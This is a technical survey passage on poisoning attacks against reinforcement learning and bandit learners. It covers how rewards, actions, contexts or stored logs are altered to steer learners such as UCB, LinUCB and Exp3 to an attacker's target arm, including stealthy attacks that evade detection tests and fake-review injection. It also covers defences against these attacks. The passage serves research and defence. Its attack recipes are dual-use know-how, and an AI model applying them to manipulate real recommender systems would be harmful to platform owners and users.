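# Training-time poisoning of rewards, environments and demonstrations in reinforcement learning

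## How a learning agent can be poisoned

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. In training-time poisoning, someone deliberately alters the scores, the environment, the stored records or the examples the agent learns from, so that it learns behaviour its owner did not intend. This is a practical danger because the owner often does not control the source of the feedback, which may be clicks from anonymous visitors or a dataset that a stranger uploaded.

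### The learning loop

A recommender system is a simple example of a learning agent. At each step, the agent observes a state (the user now on the page), picks an action (an item to recommend), receives a reward (1 for a click, 0 for none) and observes the next state. It uses this record to improve its later choices. The agent aims to maximize the sum of expected rewards, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*.

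The simplest version of the problem has no states. In a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, the learner pulls one of K arms in each of T rounds and sees only that arm's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The site can't observe whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline, so it has to explore headlines it has rarely shown as well as exploit the one with the best record so far.

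In most problems, an action also affects the situation the agent faces next. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such an environment by its states, its actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. For a robot in a maze, the state is its square, an action is a step, the reward comes from reaching the exit, and a slippery floor makes the transitions random. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "turn right at the junction".

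Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 if it lies 15 steps away and 0.84 if it lies 17 steps away, which favours the shorter route. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. If turning right at the junction reaches the exit in 15 steps and turning left takes 17, the two Q-values are 0.86 and 0.84. For the best policy, and leaving chance aside, Q-values obey a simple relation:

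Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The Q-learning algorithm starts with rough estimates and moves each one towards the right-hand side of this relation as the agent gains experience.

Regret is the reward the best fixed arm or policy would have earned minus what the learner earned. If the best headline would have drawn 100 clicks from 1,000 visitors and the site got 70, the site's regret is 30. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The difficulty of a bandit depends largely on the gap, which is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and another arm. For example, click rates of 10% and 8% leave a gap of 0.02.

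All these learners work online, meaning they gather data as they learn. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's records of past treatments. Imitation learning copies recorded demonstrations, such as a person steering a robot arm, and uses no rewards.

### Where an attacker can enter

The most studied way to poison a learning agent is to alter its rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who intercepts rewards between the environment and the learner. The attacker subtracts some amount from the reward, and the learner receives the result with no sign of the change. This attack is possible in large commercial systems because they choose arms, collect rewards and update the policy in separate places and must pass data between them.

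Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, use a recommender system to distinguish three kinds of poisoning. Blocking a real click or faking a click poisons the reward. Raising a teenager's recorded age poisons the state and could lead to unsuitable recommendations. Inserting a fake item into the agent's list poisons the action. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) focuses on action poisoning, in which the attacker replaces the agent's chosen action before it takes effect, so the agent attributes the result of the replacement to the action it chose.

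Sometimes an attacker can change the environment's transitions, meaning which state follows an action, more easily than the rewards. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of inventory management, where market supply and demand drive the transitions, so a trader who can shift demand doesn't need to alter the rewards. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies attackers who act through another agent in the same environment. A rival or partner that behaves oddly changes what the learner experiences, and the attacker doesn't have to break into any system.

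Offline learning is vulnerable in a different way, through its dataset. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how developers save money by training on shared data, which anyone can provide. A malicious provider, or someone who processes the data before it reaches the developer, can alter part of it. Demonstrations for imitation learning can be altered in the same way, but they contain only observations and actions, so there are no rewards to falsify.

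A separate and larger body of work covers interference with a trained policy at test time. The same interference can have quite different effects during training.

| Entry point | During training | Against a finished, fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Shifts the estimates of which actions pay | No effect, since the policy does not use rewards |
| Transitions | The agent learns what works in an altered world | The agent meets unfamiliar states with the same rule |
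| Observed state | False values attach to what the agent sees | A wrong action for as long as the input is false |
| Executed action | The agent credits its choice with another action's result | A wrong step, with the rule intact |
| Stored data or demonstrations | The policy rests on a false record | No effect, since training is over |
| Another agent | Its conduct shapes the policy the learner adopts | It exploits weaknesses the policy already has |

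A poisoned policy stays poisoned after the attacker has gone, whereas a policy disturbed at test time recovers once its inputs are clean. But poisoning requires access to the training process, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that interfering with training is not always feasible.

The stages can overlap. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Some newer agents learn "in context", adapting to recent rewards while their network's weights stay fixed. They keep using rewards after deployment, so the first row of the table does not apply to them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning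 Attacks* (2025) studies how to train these agents to withstand tampering.

### Why feedback changes the problem

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". An attacker who mislabels one photograph does not change the others. A reinforcement learner's choices produce its data, so an attacker who changes a reward also changes the data the learner collects next.

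Suppose 10% of visitors click on headline A and 8% click on headline B, and an attacker blocks the early clicks on A. A's recorded click rate drops below B's, so the site switches to B and few visitors see A from then on. By altering a few rewards, the attacker has prevented the site from collecting thousands of accurate observations of A. If the site continues to explore, it will still show A occasionally, and unblocked clicks would slowly correct A's recorded rate. To keep the site on B, the attacker has to block those clicks too, and the total number to block depends on how often the site returns to A.

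In problems with states, errors also spread from one state to another. Q-learning builds each estimate on the estimate for the next state, so a false reward of 1.0 on one square of the maze can add 0.86 to the value of a square 15 steps away. In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that an attack's effect may take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate.

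Feedback also makes the attacker's job harder. Someone who poisons a supervised dataset can usually inspect all of it and plan the best changes before training starts. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker targeting an online agent can see and alter only the current batch, because the later data does not exist yet. Short-sighted poisoning can backfire. In their example, an attacker who wants to lower the agent's total reward steers it towards the action with the smaller immediate reward, but that action later leads to a state with a much higher reward.

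A stored dataset does not react in this way, so offline poisoning is closer to the supervised case, though false values still spread from one state to another.

### Goal, knowledge, timing and cost

Four choices define a poisoning attack, and results that differ in any of them are hard to compare.

The attacker may want the learner to adopt a target policy or, in a bandit, a target arm. In the online setting, Rakhsha and colleagues measure success by the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target. Older work on policy teaching also alters rewards to guide a learner, but with benevolent aims, and reward shaping changes rewards only to speed up learning. Other attackers want to do general damage by making the agent learn a policy that earns as little reward as possible. Sun and colleagues argue that this is usually harder than imposing a target policy if the attacker does not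 know the environment, because the attacker must first discover the worst way to behave and then lead the agent to it. The remaining goal is to plant a hidden trigger, which requires the agent to perform well until the trigger signal appears.

The terms for what an attacker knows are the least reliable part of the vocabulary. A white-box attacker knows the environment or the learner, and a black-box attacker can only observe behaviour, but papers apply these terms to different parts of the system. In Rakhsha and colleagues' work, the attacker knows every reward and transition probability but not the agent's algorithm. Sun and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the algorithm and the current policy but not the environment. *CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on offline learners, calls its attacker "black-box" because it has no access to the training process, although it can read the whole dataset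 and edit the states, actions and rewards in it.

Some attackers alter feedback while the agent is learning, and others alter a stored dataset beforehand. "Offline" can refer to the second case, but Rakhsha and colleagues use it for an agent that receives a complete description of an already poisoned MDP and computes the best policy for it without learning from data.

Attack cost is the total size of the changes, usually the sum of absolute changes to rewards. This measure suits online attacks, where the changes add up at every step. For offline planning, Rakhsha and colleagues say that researchers more commonly use the largest single change. Researchers tend to measure attacks on datasets by the poisoning rate, the share of the data altered, and *CS-GBA* gives 5% or less as an example of a budget. Sun and colleagues limit both the number of training rounds the attacker may alter and the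 size of the change in each.

Which of two attacks counts as smaller can depend on the measure used. If one attacker changes each of 1,000 rewards by 0.01 and another changes ten of them by 1, the total change is 10 in both cases. The largest single change is a hundred times bigger in the second attack, but the poisoning rate is 100% in the first and 1% in the second. A filter for odd values might catch the ten large changes and miss the thousand small ones, while a guarantee that holds for up to 5% corrupted data would cover only the second attack.

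### What was known before 2018

Data poisoning was studied before anyone used it against reinforcement learners. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, credits Barreno and colleagues with introducing it to machine learning, and most of the work that followed dealt with supervised learning. Bandit theory already had a model of "adversarial rewards", which can be arbitrary, even chosen by an opponent to fool the algorithm. In that model the opponent's rewards are the real ones, and regret is calculated from them. In a poisoning attack, the learner sees false rewards, and it can do very well on those while doing badly on the true rewards its owner cares about.

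By 2017 several groups had shown that small changes to images could mislead trained game-playing agents. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) applied the idea during training. They attacked a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values from images, as it learned to play the video game Pong. The attacker could make small changes to the pixels of the frames the network received. The attacker knew what was being rewarded but had no access to the score, the network or its training procedure.

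Before the game began, the attacker trained a separate DQN on the negative of the score to get a policy for losing, and set up a replica of the victim that would learn from the same observations. During play, the attacker looked up the losing policy's action for the coming state, computed pixel changes that made the replica rate that action highest, and showed the altered frame to the victim. A DQN adjusts its Q-values towards a target, the reward plus the discounted best Q-value of the next state, so a false next frame corrupts that target.

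The scheme works only if changes computed on one network also fool another. Behzadan and Munir tested two standard techniques for computing such changes and found that more than 70% of the changes also affected a second network trained on the same game memory. In the full attack, the victim's reward quickly fell below that of an undisturbed network, and the victim kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

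It is less clear how much of this was poisoning. The attacker altered observations throughout, and the published comparison covers only play under attack, so it cannot show whether the network had learned badly or was being fooled by the current frame. Later papers classify the attack differently. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it among attacks on observations during training, while *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* puts it with test-time attacks. Sun and colleagues object that the method treats actions like labels in supervised learning and ignores how each action influences later ones. In their own experiments, one of the two crafting techniques failed against agents that learn a policy directly, whose choices are more random.

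The attacker in the Pong experiment never altered the score. When Jun and colleagues studied reward poisoning a year later, they wrote that "little is known" about adversarial attacks on stochastic bandits, although industry already relied on such learners to choose news articles and advertisements.

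## Attacks on bandit learners (from 2018)

Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can make a standard bandit learner pull a bad arm in almost every round by changing the rewards by a total amount that grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds. Log T only doubles as T goes from a thousand to a million, so an attacker who can corrupt a website's rewards for a day can probably keep doing so for years.

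The attacker sees each pull and can change its reward. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds while the average size of the reward change per round also shrinks to zero. The changes needed depend on each arm's gap to the target arm, meaning its mean reward minus the target's.

### Lowering the other arms

An attacker could make the target arm look best by raising its rewards or by lowering the other arms' rewards. If the attacker raises the target's rewards and the attack works, the learner pulls the target in nearly every round, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time, so the total change grows linearly in T. Lowering the other arms' rewards requires changes only when the learner pulls one of those arms. Once the target looks best, a learner with logarithmic regret does this only about log T times. The attacker therefore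 needs fewer changes against a learner that settles faster on the best arm.

An attacker who knew every arm's mean reward could use what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by that arm's gap (its mean minus the target's) plus a small margin. Every other arm then looks slightly worse than the target, and the expected total change to the rewards is on the order of log T times the sum of these per-pull reductions across arms.

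The constant attack needs less knowledge. The attacker subtracts the same amount A from every reward that does not come from the target. This works if and only if A exceeds the largest gap. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, A = 0.3 leaves the second arm ahead of the target, and the learner settles on that arm. A = 1 works, but it lowers the rewards of both arms by far more than necessary. An attacker who doesn't know the gaps can't be sure that A is large enough.

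### Attacks that need no knowledge of the means

Jun and colleagues' main contribution was to replace the unknown means with averages that the attacker computes during the run. The attacker must know the noise level σ and needs a bound on how far an average can be from the truth:

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of N true rewards from any arm stays within β(N) of that arm's mean throughout the run.

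The simpler victim is ε-greedy, which pulls a random arm with a small, usually shrinking probability and otherwise pulls the arm with the best recorded average. When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put that arm's average 2β(N) below the target's, where N counts the target's pulls. The margin is doubled because the target's average might be β(N) too high now and almost as much too low later. The target then always has the best recorded average, so the learner pulls other arms only when it explores at random. If the exploration probability falls in proportion to 1/t, the total change to the rewards grows with the sum of the gaps times log T, plus a smaller term for noise.

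UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", explores more systematically. In round t it pulls the arm with the highest value of

recorded average + 3σ√(log t / N),

where N is now the number of times it has pulled that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing, so UCB always returns to it eventually. The attacker therefore adds an extra margin Δ₀ and pushes the pulled arm's average to 2β + Δ₀ below the target's. UCB can return to that arm only while its bonus is at least Δ₀, which means N can be no larger than 9σ² log t / Δ₀².

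This reasoning leads to the paper's Theorem 2. Write n = 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB makes at most (K − 1)n pulls of non-target arms, and the attacker pays at most

n · Σ(Δᵢ + Δ₀) + σ(K − 1) · √( 32n · log(π²Kn²/3δ) ),

where the sum runs over the non-target arms and Δᵢ is arm i's gap, or zero if the arm is already worse than the target.

With two arms, a gap of 0.5, noise σ = 0.1, margin Δ₀ = 0.1, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, n = 2 + 9 × ln(1,000,000), or about 126. UCB therefore pulls the better arm at most 126 times. The first part of the attacker's total change to the rewards is 126 × 0.6, or about 76, and the second is about 24, for a total of about 100. The learner's owner loses 0.5 on each of the other 999,874 pulls, or almost 500,000 in expected reward. If the attacker had instead raised the target arm's reward by 0.6 on every pull, the total change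 would have been about 600,000.

The attacker makes its largest changes to the rewards early. Suppose the first reward from each arm equals its mean, 0.5 for the better arm and 0 for the target. UCB then pulls the better arm again. Because the attacker has seen the target only once, it needs a wide safety margin and has to subtract about 2.45 from a reward of 0.5. The better arm's average falls so far that UCB doesn't return to it for more than 100,000 rounds. In simulations, Jun and colleagues also saw a large attack near the start, after which the total change to the rewards grew slowly.

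A larger margin can reduce the total change the attacker makes to the rewards. If the attacker knows T in advance and sets Δ₀ to σ√(log T), which is 0.37 in the example, the same formulas give at most 11 off-target pulls and a total change of about 15. The part of the total that depends on the gaps then stops growing with T, so this attack needs less total change than the oracle attack, which does not use the victim's algorithm.

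In simulations, the attacks made both learners pull the target arm in almost every round. The ε-greedy learner pulled it 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 times without the attack. UCB pulled it in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without the attack.

### Stored data and unknown learners

Many systems collect a batch of data and retrain overnight instead of updating after every click, which gives an attacker time to edit the whole batch. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) formulate this attack as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest changes to the stored rewards, measured by the sum of their squares, that make the learner pull the target arm in the next round with probability at least 1 − δ.

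For ε-greedy, the attack must raise the target arm's average reward above every other arm's by a small margin. For UCB, the same must hold after each arm's exploration bonus is added to its average. Both conditions are linear in the reward changes, so standard software finds the best attack quickly. Thompson sampling draws a random plausible value for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, which makes the exact condition intractable. Liu and Shroff replace it with a stricter condition that is easy to solve, so the attack still works but may change the rewards more than necessary.

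An offline attacker may do best by mostly raising the target arm's rewards, which is a bad strategy online. Suppose the log holds 900 records of a good arm with an average reward of 0.5 and 100 records of the target with an average of 0. Shifting an arm's average by d means shifting each of its m records by d, for a total squared change of md². The smallest total that closes the gap comes from lowering the good arm's average by 0.05 and raising the target's by 0.45. The target has few records in the log, and the attacker alters each of them once. Online, the learner keeps pulling the target, so the attacker would have to keep raising its rewards.

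Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 simulated attacks on five-armed bandits with 1,000 stored rewards, and all of them succeeded. Success meant controlling the learner until its next update, a weaker goal than Jun and colleagues' near-permanent control. They measured effort as the Euclidean norm of the reward changes divided by that of the original rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

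Liu and Shroff also proposed an online attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the learner's algorithm. In their "adaptive attack by constant estimation" (ACE), the attacker records the true rewards and uses them to estimate each gap. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts from the reward the estimated gap plus the β terms for the pulled arm and the target arm. ACE is therefore a version of the constant attack in which the constant is deliberately set high and updated as rewards arrive. Their theorem covers any learner with logarithmic regret, with a total change to the rewards on the order of log T times the sum, over the non-target arms, of the gap plus 4β(1).

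That extra term can be large. In the two-armed example, 4β(1) is about 1.25 and the gap is only 0.5. In simulation, ACE changed rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy and by much more than their attack on UCB.

Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, also point out a problem with the claim that ACE works on every such learner. ACE subtracts a different amount each time, so the learner faces arms whose rewards drift, and a regret guarantee for fixed reward distributions needn't hold for drifting ones. Their attack instead replaces every off-target reward with random noise around zero. If expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they assume, the altered problem is a stationary bandit in which the target is the best arm, so the learner's own guarantee ensures that the attack works. However, the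 change per off-target pull doesn't shrink over time, whereas with ACE it can.

### Contextual bandits

A news site may choose different headlines for different visitors. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a list of numbers describing the visitor, called the context, before picking an arm. In the usual linear model, each arm has its own weights, and its expected reward is the weighted sum of the numbers in the context. LinUCB estimates these weights from past data and adds an exploration bonus, as UCB does.

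*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who edits the day's rewards before the nightly update so that the learner shows a chosen article to one kind of visitor. Finding the smallest edit is an easy optimisation problem, as in Liu and Shroff's later work. The attack was tested on a click log from Yahoo!'s front page, using about three hours of 1 May 2009 when the pool of 20 articles didn't change. The learner trained on 8,000 visits, each described by six numbers, and the target was the article it rated worst for the chosen visitor. Rewards had to be 0 or 1, so the attacker could only flip them.

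| Visitor type under attack | Appearances in the test data | Rewards flipped, out of 8,000 | Test visits where the chosen article changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 (1.0%) | 53.9% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 (0.1%) | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 (0.2%) | 50.4% |

All three attacks succeeded. Every flip changed a non-click on the target article into a click, on a visit similar to the chosen visitor's. This is consistent with small changes to a stored log being enough to promote an arm with few good records.

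As the last column shows, two of the three attacks changed the recommendation on about half of all visits, which the site's owner could easily notice. In simulations, the median side effect fell from 43.5% to 3.5% of visitors as Ma and colleagues increased the number of features, so attacks may be harder to spot on a site that describes its visitors in more detail. The attacker can change the estimated reward but not the exploration bonus, so it cannot target some visitors when the log contains nothing relevant to them. As the log grows, fewer visitors are protected.

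Garcelon and colleagues attacked contextual learners online. Their noise attack carries over directly to this setting and works on any no-regret learner with bounded rewards. Against LinUCB, they show that the number of off-target pulls grows at most roughly as (d log T)², where d is the number of features. A version designed for LinUCB needs O(log T) total corruption.

They also showed that an attacker can leave the rewards alone and falsify the context. When LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies all the visitor's features by a factor such as 4. LinUCB still picks the same arm, because its choice doesn't depend on the overall scale of the features. The visitor then produces an unaltered reward, perhaps 0.8, which LinUCB records against the multiplied features. Its estimate for the original features therefore drifts towards 0.2, and after enough of these rounds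 the arm looks worse than the target. This attack requires more inside knowledge, since the attacker has to predict LinUCB's choice and know a lower limit on the target's expected reward. In a harder variant, the attacker controls the data of only one user, for instance through malware on that person's computer, and succeeds only under certain conditions.

An attacker can also swap the learner's chosen actions. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, steer LinUCB this way with a number of swaps that grows only logarithmically over time. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found that correlations between arms' rewards in linear bandits can make some attack goals impossible.

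### Can the learner notice?

In the two-armed example, the first altered reward was −1.95, from an arm that had just given 0.5 and whose noise is 0.1. A change that large is easy to see in the log. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) introduces a statistical test to detect such changes. After each pull, the learner computes an interval of ±β(N) around the arm's recorded average. Without an attack, all the intervals for one arm should contain its true mean, so they should share at least one point. If they don't, the learner raises an alarm. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

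In the example, the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81 after the better arm's first pull. After the second pull, whose reward the attacker has altered, it runs from about −0.98 to −0.47, so the alarm goes off at the first attack. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability, and early enough to stop it from succeeding.

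Wang and colleagues designed a stealthy attack for an attacker who knows about the test. The attacker lowers each arm's rewards by a fixed amount from the first pull, so they look like the rewards of a consistently bad arm. This doesn't work for the first arm the learner pulls, because the attacker has no other reward to judge by at that point. From then on, the attacker can lower that arm's average only as far as the test allows. If the arm's first recorded reward is more than β(1) above the target's mean, no undetected attack on UCB or ε-greedy is likely to succeed. If it is below that level, the stealthy attack works with high probability, and the total change to the rewards is still on the order of log T. In the example, β(1) is 0.31 and the gap is 0.5, so a stealthy attacker would usually fail if UCB started with the better arm.

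This protection is real but narrow. It depends on the random value of a single reward, and Wang and colleagues constructed other learning algorithms on which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds. They also do not settle what a learner should do after an alarm. The attacker has difficulty with the first arm because it does not know how low a reward must be. When rewards have a known minimum, as clicks do, Garcelon and colleagues' attacker can substitute noise around that minimum from the first round, and the resulting stream of rewards is consistent.

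### Learners built for hostile rewards

Algorithms for adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, randomise their choices and guarantee low regret for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, so they might seem immune to poisoning.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) showed that adversarial bandit algorithms are vulnerable to attack, because their regret guarantee covers only the losses the learner sees. Suppose the learner's regret over T rounds grows no faster than Tᵖ, where p is 1/2 for Exp3, and the loss of the attacker's target arm always stays at least ρ below the maximum of 1. The attacker leaves the target arm's loss unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Each pull of another arm then adds at least ρ to the learner's regret on the reported losses. Since that regret is at most of order Tᵖ, the learner can pull other arms only about Tᵖ/ρ times, and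 the total change the attacker makes to the losses has the same bound.

The attack is hardest when the target arm's true loss is already 1. The attacker can't raise the other arms' losses above 1, so it must lower the target's reported loss in nearly every round. Ma and Zhou keep the total change to the losses sublinear in the number of rounds, T, by shrinking the reduction over time. Against Exp3, the attacker caps the target's reported loss at 1 − t^(−1/4) in round t, which is 0.9 in round 10,000 and about 0.97 in round one million. The total change is of order T^(3/4).

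Ma and Zhou also proved that any attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm must change the losses by a total of at least order Tᵖ against some learner with that regret rate. This lower bound matches their attack in the easier case. When the target has the maximum loss, a gap remains. For Exp3, the lower bound is of order T^(1/2) and their attack needs T^(3/4), which over a million rounds is 1,000 versus about 32,000, ignoring constants.

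In a simulation of a million rounds of the easier case, Exp3 picked the target 98.5% of the time under attack and 1.5% without it, at an average attack cost of 0.01 per round. In the hard case, the attack reached 92.4% at 0.11 per round. A version of Exp3 designed to tolerate corruption resisted better, especially when set to tolerate more of it. Set to tolerate a total of T^0.5, it picked the target in 98.3% of rounds in the easier case and 89.7% in the hard one. Set for T^0.9, a level at which it can no longer match Exp3's regret, it still picked the target in 63.2% and 50.7% of rounds. Ma and Zhou note that low regret is the wrong defence against this kind of attacker, because a learner can choose the target every time and still have low regret if the target is only slightly worse than the best arm.

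### Fake records instead of edited rewards

All the online attacks described so far give the attacker the power to intercept what real users send. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of restaurant customers. What people can do is register fake accounts. The interception model therefore gives the attacker too much power over genuine feedback, and too little freedom in another respect, since a fake user can review any restaurant and not just the one the system recommended. Many attacks in the earlier model also assume that rewards can take any value, whereas a star rating can't go below one. (In that older model, Zeng and colleagues credit Zuo, in 2024, with optimal attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling and matching lower bounds.)

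The attacker can only add fake records with valid rewards. Against UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has pulled a non-target arm a set number of times, then adds enough minimum-value records to lower that arm's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. Suppose viewers liked a film in 60% of 346 showings, for an average of 0.6, and the estimate for the target film is 0.2. The attacker needs 692 fake dislikes to lower the first film's average to 0.2. UCB then counts 1,038 records for that film, which also shrinks its exploration bonus. The number of fake records grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T.

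Zeng and colleagues tested this on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation dataset, with ten films and the least popular one as the target. After a million records, UCB had picked the target 99.68% of the time. When the same fake records were added at random times, the figure was 0.02%, so the attack depends on timing. Splitting the fakes into batches of at most ten, with pauses between them, worked equally well, which helps an attacker because a sudden flood of bad reviews looks suspicious. The tests did not include a learner that filters or audits its data, and the model ignores user identities, which real platforms use to find fake accounts. Zeng and colleagues also warn that genuine feedback from customers who found the restaurant by themselves dilutes the fakes. If it arrives at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fakes at a steady rate too.

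The fake-dislike strategy takes many more fake dislikes when the target is close to the minimum. If the cautious estimate in the film example were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the attacker would need about 10,000 for that one competitor. Real manipulators often praise their own product instead. Researchers have observed Amazon sellers refunding purchases in return for five-star reviews. Zeng, Poon and colleagues asked in *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) when that is the better strategy. Their attacker adds fake records to the historical data a new system starts from, and can't intervene after launch. They compare attacks by the number of fake records needed.

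Fake high rewards for the target arm help it against every competitor at once, but their effect fades as genuine feedback on the target accumulates. Fake low rewards for a competitor have a lasting effect because a suppressed arm gets no new feedback, but the attacker has to inject them separately for each competitor. With K arms and T rounds, if the target's reward is well above the minimum, fake low rewards are enough, and the attack needs on the order of K log T records. If the target's reward is very close to the minimum, the smallest attack on UCB needs on the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3) records, two-thirds of which are high rewards for the target. With two arms, rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the leading term is about 59,000 fake records. That is only about 6% of the number of rounds, but far more than the logarithmic bounds of 2018 would suggest.

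## Bandit learners that tolerate corruption (from 2018)

In the two-armed example of the previous section, an attacker who changed UCB's rewards by a total of about 100 reduced the reward it earned over a million rounds by almost 500,000. A better learner would lose reward in proportion to the tampering. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) made this goal precise by asking how much extra regret a learner must incur if the changes to the rewards add up to C.

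Lykouris and colleagues had click fraud in mind. A bot can run searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and never click on it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular. Most visitors are still genuine, but an algorithm such as Exp3 can't take advantage of that because it is designed for settings where an adversary could choose every reward. Lykouris and colleagues wanted an algorithm that nearly matches UCB when the total corruption, C, is zero and gets worse gradually as C grows, without knowing C in advance.

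### Layers that learn at different speeds

In their model, the learner starts each round by setting a probability for each arm, and the environment draws a reward for every arm. The attacker sees the probabilities and rewards, and can change any of the rewards before the learner draws its arm. The corruption level C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round. Changing an arm's reward can therefore add to C even when the learner pulls a different arm.

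Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a standard algorithm that pulls the arms in rotation, keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and permanently drops an arm once its interval lies entirely below another arm's. On uncorrupted data, the algorithm drops an arm with gap Δ after about log T/Δ² pulls. An attacker can get the best arm dropped by corrupting on the order of log T rounds at the start.

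A learner that knew C could protect itself with wider confidence intervals. A total change of C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so adding C/n to the usual half-width of √(log(2KT/δ)/n) keeps the true mean inside the interval with high probability. But the learner then explores for longer even if nobody attacks.

To avoid needing C, the algorithm runs about log₂ T copies of arm elimination side by side, or 20 copies for a million rounds. In each round the learner picks one copy, called a layer, at random, choosing layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and adding the small leftover probability to layer 1. The chosen layer pulls whichever of its remaining arms it has tried least, records the reward, and drops an arm if the intervals allow it. The other layers don't use that reward. When a layer drops an arm, every faster layer drops it too. If the chosen layer has no arms left,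 the learner pulls any arm remaining in the fastest layer that isn't empty.

The slow layers are safe because the attacker has to commit before the learner draws a layer. With C = 100, layer 7 plays in one round out of 128, so it receives only about 0.8 of the corruption on average. Faster layers may drop the wrong arm or keep a bad one, and layer 7 eventually overrules them. This takes time. Layer 7 needs on the order of log T/Δ² pulls of a bad arm before it can drop it, and for each round it plays, the other layers play about 127. A bad arm can therefore survive roughly C times longer than it would on honest data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

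Σ [ (KC · log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δᵢ ] · log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over the arms other than the best. Here C multiplies the usual regret. With two arms, a gap of 0.5, a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and C = 100, the expression comes to about 123,000, before a constant factor.

Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data must incur some loss proportional to C. With two arms, such an algorithm can pull the worse one only about log T/Δ² times in T rounds, so there must be long stretches in which it rarely pulls the arm that looks worse. An attacker who corrupts all the rounds before one of these stretches can make the best arm look worse, and the learner then rarely pulls it during the stretch. For some corruption levels, the learner has regret of order C with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. This left a wide gap between the lower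 bound of C and an upper bound that multiplies C by K, 1/Δ and two logarithms.

### Giving bad arms another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, closed most of the gap with an algorithm that never eliminates an arm. They named it BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs that grow about fourfold in length. At the end of each epoch, BARBAR estimates every arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone. In the next epoch it draws arms at random, with probabilities proportional to one over the square of the estimated gap. An arm that looks twice as far behind the best gets a quarter as many pulls, but it always gets some. The regret is, with high probability, at most of order

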